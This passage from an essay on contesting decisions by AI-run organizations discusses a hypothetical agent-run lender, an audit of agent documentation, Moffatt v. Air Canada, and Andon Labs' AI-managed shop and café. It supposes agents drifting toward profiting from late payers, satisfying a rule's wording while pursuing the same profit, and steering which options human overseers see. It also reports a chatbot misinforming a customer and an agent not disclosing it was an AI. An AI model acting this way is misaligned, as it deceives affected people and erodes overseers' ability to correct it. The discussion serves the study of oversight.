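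Learning from appeals could make the lender's drift worse. Appeals come only from applicants it refused, so the agents can learn from them that they were too strict, but not that a loan or its terms were a mistake. An approved borrower struggling to pay late fees would need another way to tell them.

### What the public can see of AI agents

To notice such changes, outsiders need to know what an organization's agents do and how to challenge it. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined how much of this information is public. They collected 63 documents about AI agents that do more than produce text: 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical manuals, engineers' notes and governance frameworks. One coder rated each document's description of several functions as clear, partial, or unclear or absent.

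Under the coding rules, a document clearly showed traces, meaning records of what an agent did, only if it described something like an event history. A demonstration of the final result did not count. For contestability, the document had to describe a way for a person to challenge an action and get a review or a remedy. A feedback form with no documented review was not enough.

| Function | Clear | Partial | Unclear, absent or not applicable |
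|---|---|---|---|
| The tools through which the agent acts | 40 | 15 | 8 |
| Traces of what it did | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 | 15 | 18 |
| A pause for checking before an action with consequences | 6 | 40 | 17 |
| A checker independent of the agent | 4 | 36 | 23 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 | 38 | 23 |
| A route to challenge an action | 1 | 28 | 34 |

Of the 63 documents, only the framework for contestable AI by Alfrink and colleagues clearly explained how somebody could challenge what an agent had done, and it does not describe any particular agent. Yet almost half of the other 62 acknowledged that agents affect people other than their users.

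These figures do not show how many agents lack an appeals process. A company might describe a good one in its terms of service, which the sample would miss. Most research papers are about what an agent can do, so there was little reason to discuss complaints in them. The researchers also chose documents for their technical detail rather than at random, and no second person independently checked the coding. The 17 sources that were not ordinary research papers showed the same imbalance, so academic writing habits are less likely to explain all of it.

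The audit is better evidence about what an outsider can find out. The tenants in the seaside town could perhaps learn from such documents that lending agents keep detailed logs, but they would not learn whom to write to. Shi and DiFranzo warn that good records can become a substitute for accountability, because an organization that logs everything looks responsible even if nobody outside can use the logs to get anything corrected. The lender could give engineers every trace they asked for and still fail the tracing condition if nobody is accountable for what the logs contain.

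### When nobody accepts the challenge

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt looked for a flight to Toronto on Air Canada's website. The airline's chatbot told him that he could travel first and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days, although another page of the website said that the fare could not be claimed after travel. He applied within a week, and the airline refused.

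In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It did not explain why. The tribunal observed that this in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which it called "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay Moffatt $812.02, including interest and fees.

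If the company had successfully argued that it was not responsible for its chatbot, Moffatt would have had a valid complaint against software with no money and no legal duty to reply. An AI-run organization could try the same argument about nearly everything it does, because agents do most of its work. The tribunal's reasoning should usually defeat that argument, since a company that is responsible for one chatbot is probably responsible for all its other agents too.

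The ruling identifies who has to pay, but tracing requires more than that. Moffatt could get his refund without anyone at the airline understanding how the chatbot had produced its answer. Someone who wants a company to stop seeking out late payers, however, needs to reach a person who can understand the practice and end it.

Air Canada's response also shows that an organization can act on a fault in its system without compensating the person who reported it. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but Moffatt still did not get his money. The Robodebt officials did the opposite, giving up individual debts while keeping the method. An AI-run organization might likewise use complaints to find faults and improve steadily while giving nothing to the people who complained.

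Challenges that reach nobody leave little evidence. The 43 disputes that Pi and colleagues studied could not include people who never found out whom to blame, so the study cannot measure how often that happens.

### A shop and a café run by agents

Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, has put agents in charge of real businesses to see what happens. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company card, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026 and had not made a profit by August.

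That month Luna became the first AI boss known to have dismissed a human worker, according to an Andon Labs statement quoted in Pirate Wires. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) attributes the firing in its title to Claude, the AI model Luna runs on. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) gives a more complicated account, based on records of Luna's conversations. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and had responded to the lateness with warnings and extra training. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to look up its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

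This is some evidence that getting from a case to a rule is harder than it was for the invented lender. Luna could write a rule and apply it when reminded, but people had to notice that Luna was not applying it. One shop can't show whether this is a lasting weakness. Better record-keeping could probably keep an agent from forgetting a policy. A more reliable agent would also have given people at Andon Labs less reason to check on it.

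The worker could contest the dismissal because his employer was Andon Labs, not Luna. He had guaranteed pay and ordinary legal protection, and the company says nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone. But in its launch statement, quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*, the company limits this promise to the present and predicts that such guarantees will become intractable as AI-run businesses spread.

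According to Saporiti's *Andon Market, the shop run by an artificial intelligence*, Luna did not tell job candidates or suppliers at the outset that it was an AI. A rejected candidate who doesn't know that software interviewed her has no reason to ask for a human. *On Running a Real Business*, a page on the shop's website written in Luna's voice, states that Luna owns the outcomes of its decisions. A supplier with a grievance might take this literally and complain only to Luna, although Andon Labs holds the lease and employs the staff.

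Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that the company gave an agent called Mona a lease, a budget and full authority over operations. Fortune (2026) reports that when the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, screened applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers without human help. Sweden is in the EU, so an applicant rejected by the agent without human involvement could probably invoke Article 22 and ask Andon Labs to have a person reconsider. A rival café that lost its customers to Mona's prices would have no decision to contest, nor would a neighbour who disliked the opening hours.

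For now, people who object to the purpose of either business know they can take their objection to Andon Labs. The company chose that purpose, its founders give interviews, and it could close the shop at any time. This depends on a small company following two experiments closely, and an owner with 500 such shops could not follow each one as closely.

### A human forum with power over rules and aims

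A defender of contestation can concede all of the lender's failures and attribute them to the forum that hears challenges. The lender's agents hear challenges to their own rules, and its human reviewer can only overturn refusals. An independent body of people with authority over the lender's rules and aims could hear both the borrower who objects to late fees and the tenants. If it agreed with them, the lender would have to change course, and people would then be directing the organization through contestation.

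This is the best answer to the critics, and it could work, but the forum would need much that appeal bodies usually lack. It could not judge whether the lender had drifted without a written statement of the lender's aim. Baum and colleagues propose that whoever deploys an agent should write down its purposes, what it may and may not do, the values it should weigh when no rule applies, and when it must hand a matter to a person. The lender's board would have to write this document, and the agents must not be able to edit it. For example, it might state that the lender earns its money from interest and that the agents must stop and ask if late fees exceed 5% of income. That condition would have revealed the drift towards late payers long before the end of the year.

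The forum would also have to hear people who never applied for a loan and open an inquiry when nobody has complained. Baum and colleagues add that people need resources as well as recognized standing. The tenants would need someone to pay for an investigation into who financed the holiday flats.

The forum's members could not rely on the agents to tell them what was going on. Shi and DiFranzo note that a person who sees only an agent's own summary will share its blind spots, and that a second AI model may not help if it works from the same incomplete record. The forum would need direct access to the lender's accounts and decisions, and its own staff to analyse them. No human would have time to read a million explanations, but a single page comparing this year's borrowers, fees and refusals with last year's might be enough to show where to look.

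The forum also has to decide quickly, because if it takes six months to find that the holiday loans are harmful, the tenants will already have moved. Shi and DiFranzo recommend that agents pause before actions that are hard to reverse, so the lender might have to wait for approval before it enters a new kind of lending. When the forum orders a change, the agents have to adopt it promptly and everywhere. Somebody would have to test that they had, because an agent could follow the new wording and find another way to make the same profit.

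A critic could say that a body with these powers looks more like a regulator or a second board than a forum for hearing challenges, since it chooses what to investigate, approves new business in advance and can reject the company's purpose. Companies would object that outsiders should make a private business obey the law but not decide its purpose. The defender can answer that contestation includes challenges to aims, so a forum for such challenges needs power over aims. But in that case, this lender stays under human direction partly because the forum can act before anyone objects.

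Even with this forum, the agents might keep most of the initiative. Suppose the forum rejects the preference for late payers and tells the board to come back with a new aim. The board asks the agents for proposals, they write five, and the forum approves the one it likes best. People made the final choice, but the agents chose the options and wrote the case for each. To avoid this, the board or the forum needs people who know enough about lending to write proposals themselves, and a lender that has replaced all its staff will have to find them elsewhere.

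Baum and colleagues take a stricter position on high-risk uses. They think an organization should wait to deploy an agent until people can inspect and correct its conduct well enough to oversee it. For the lender, that would mean hiring loan officers again.
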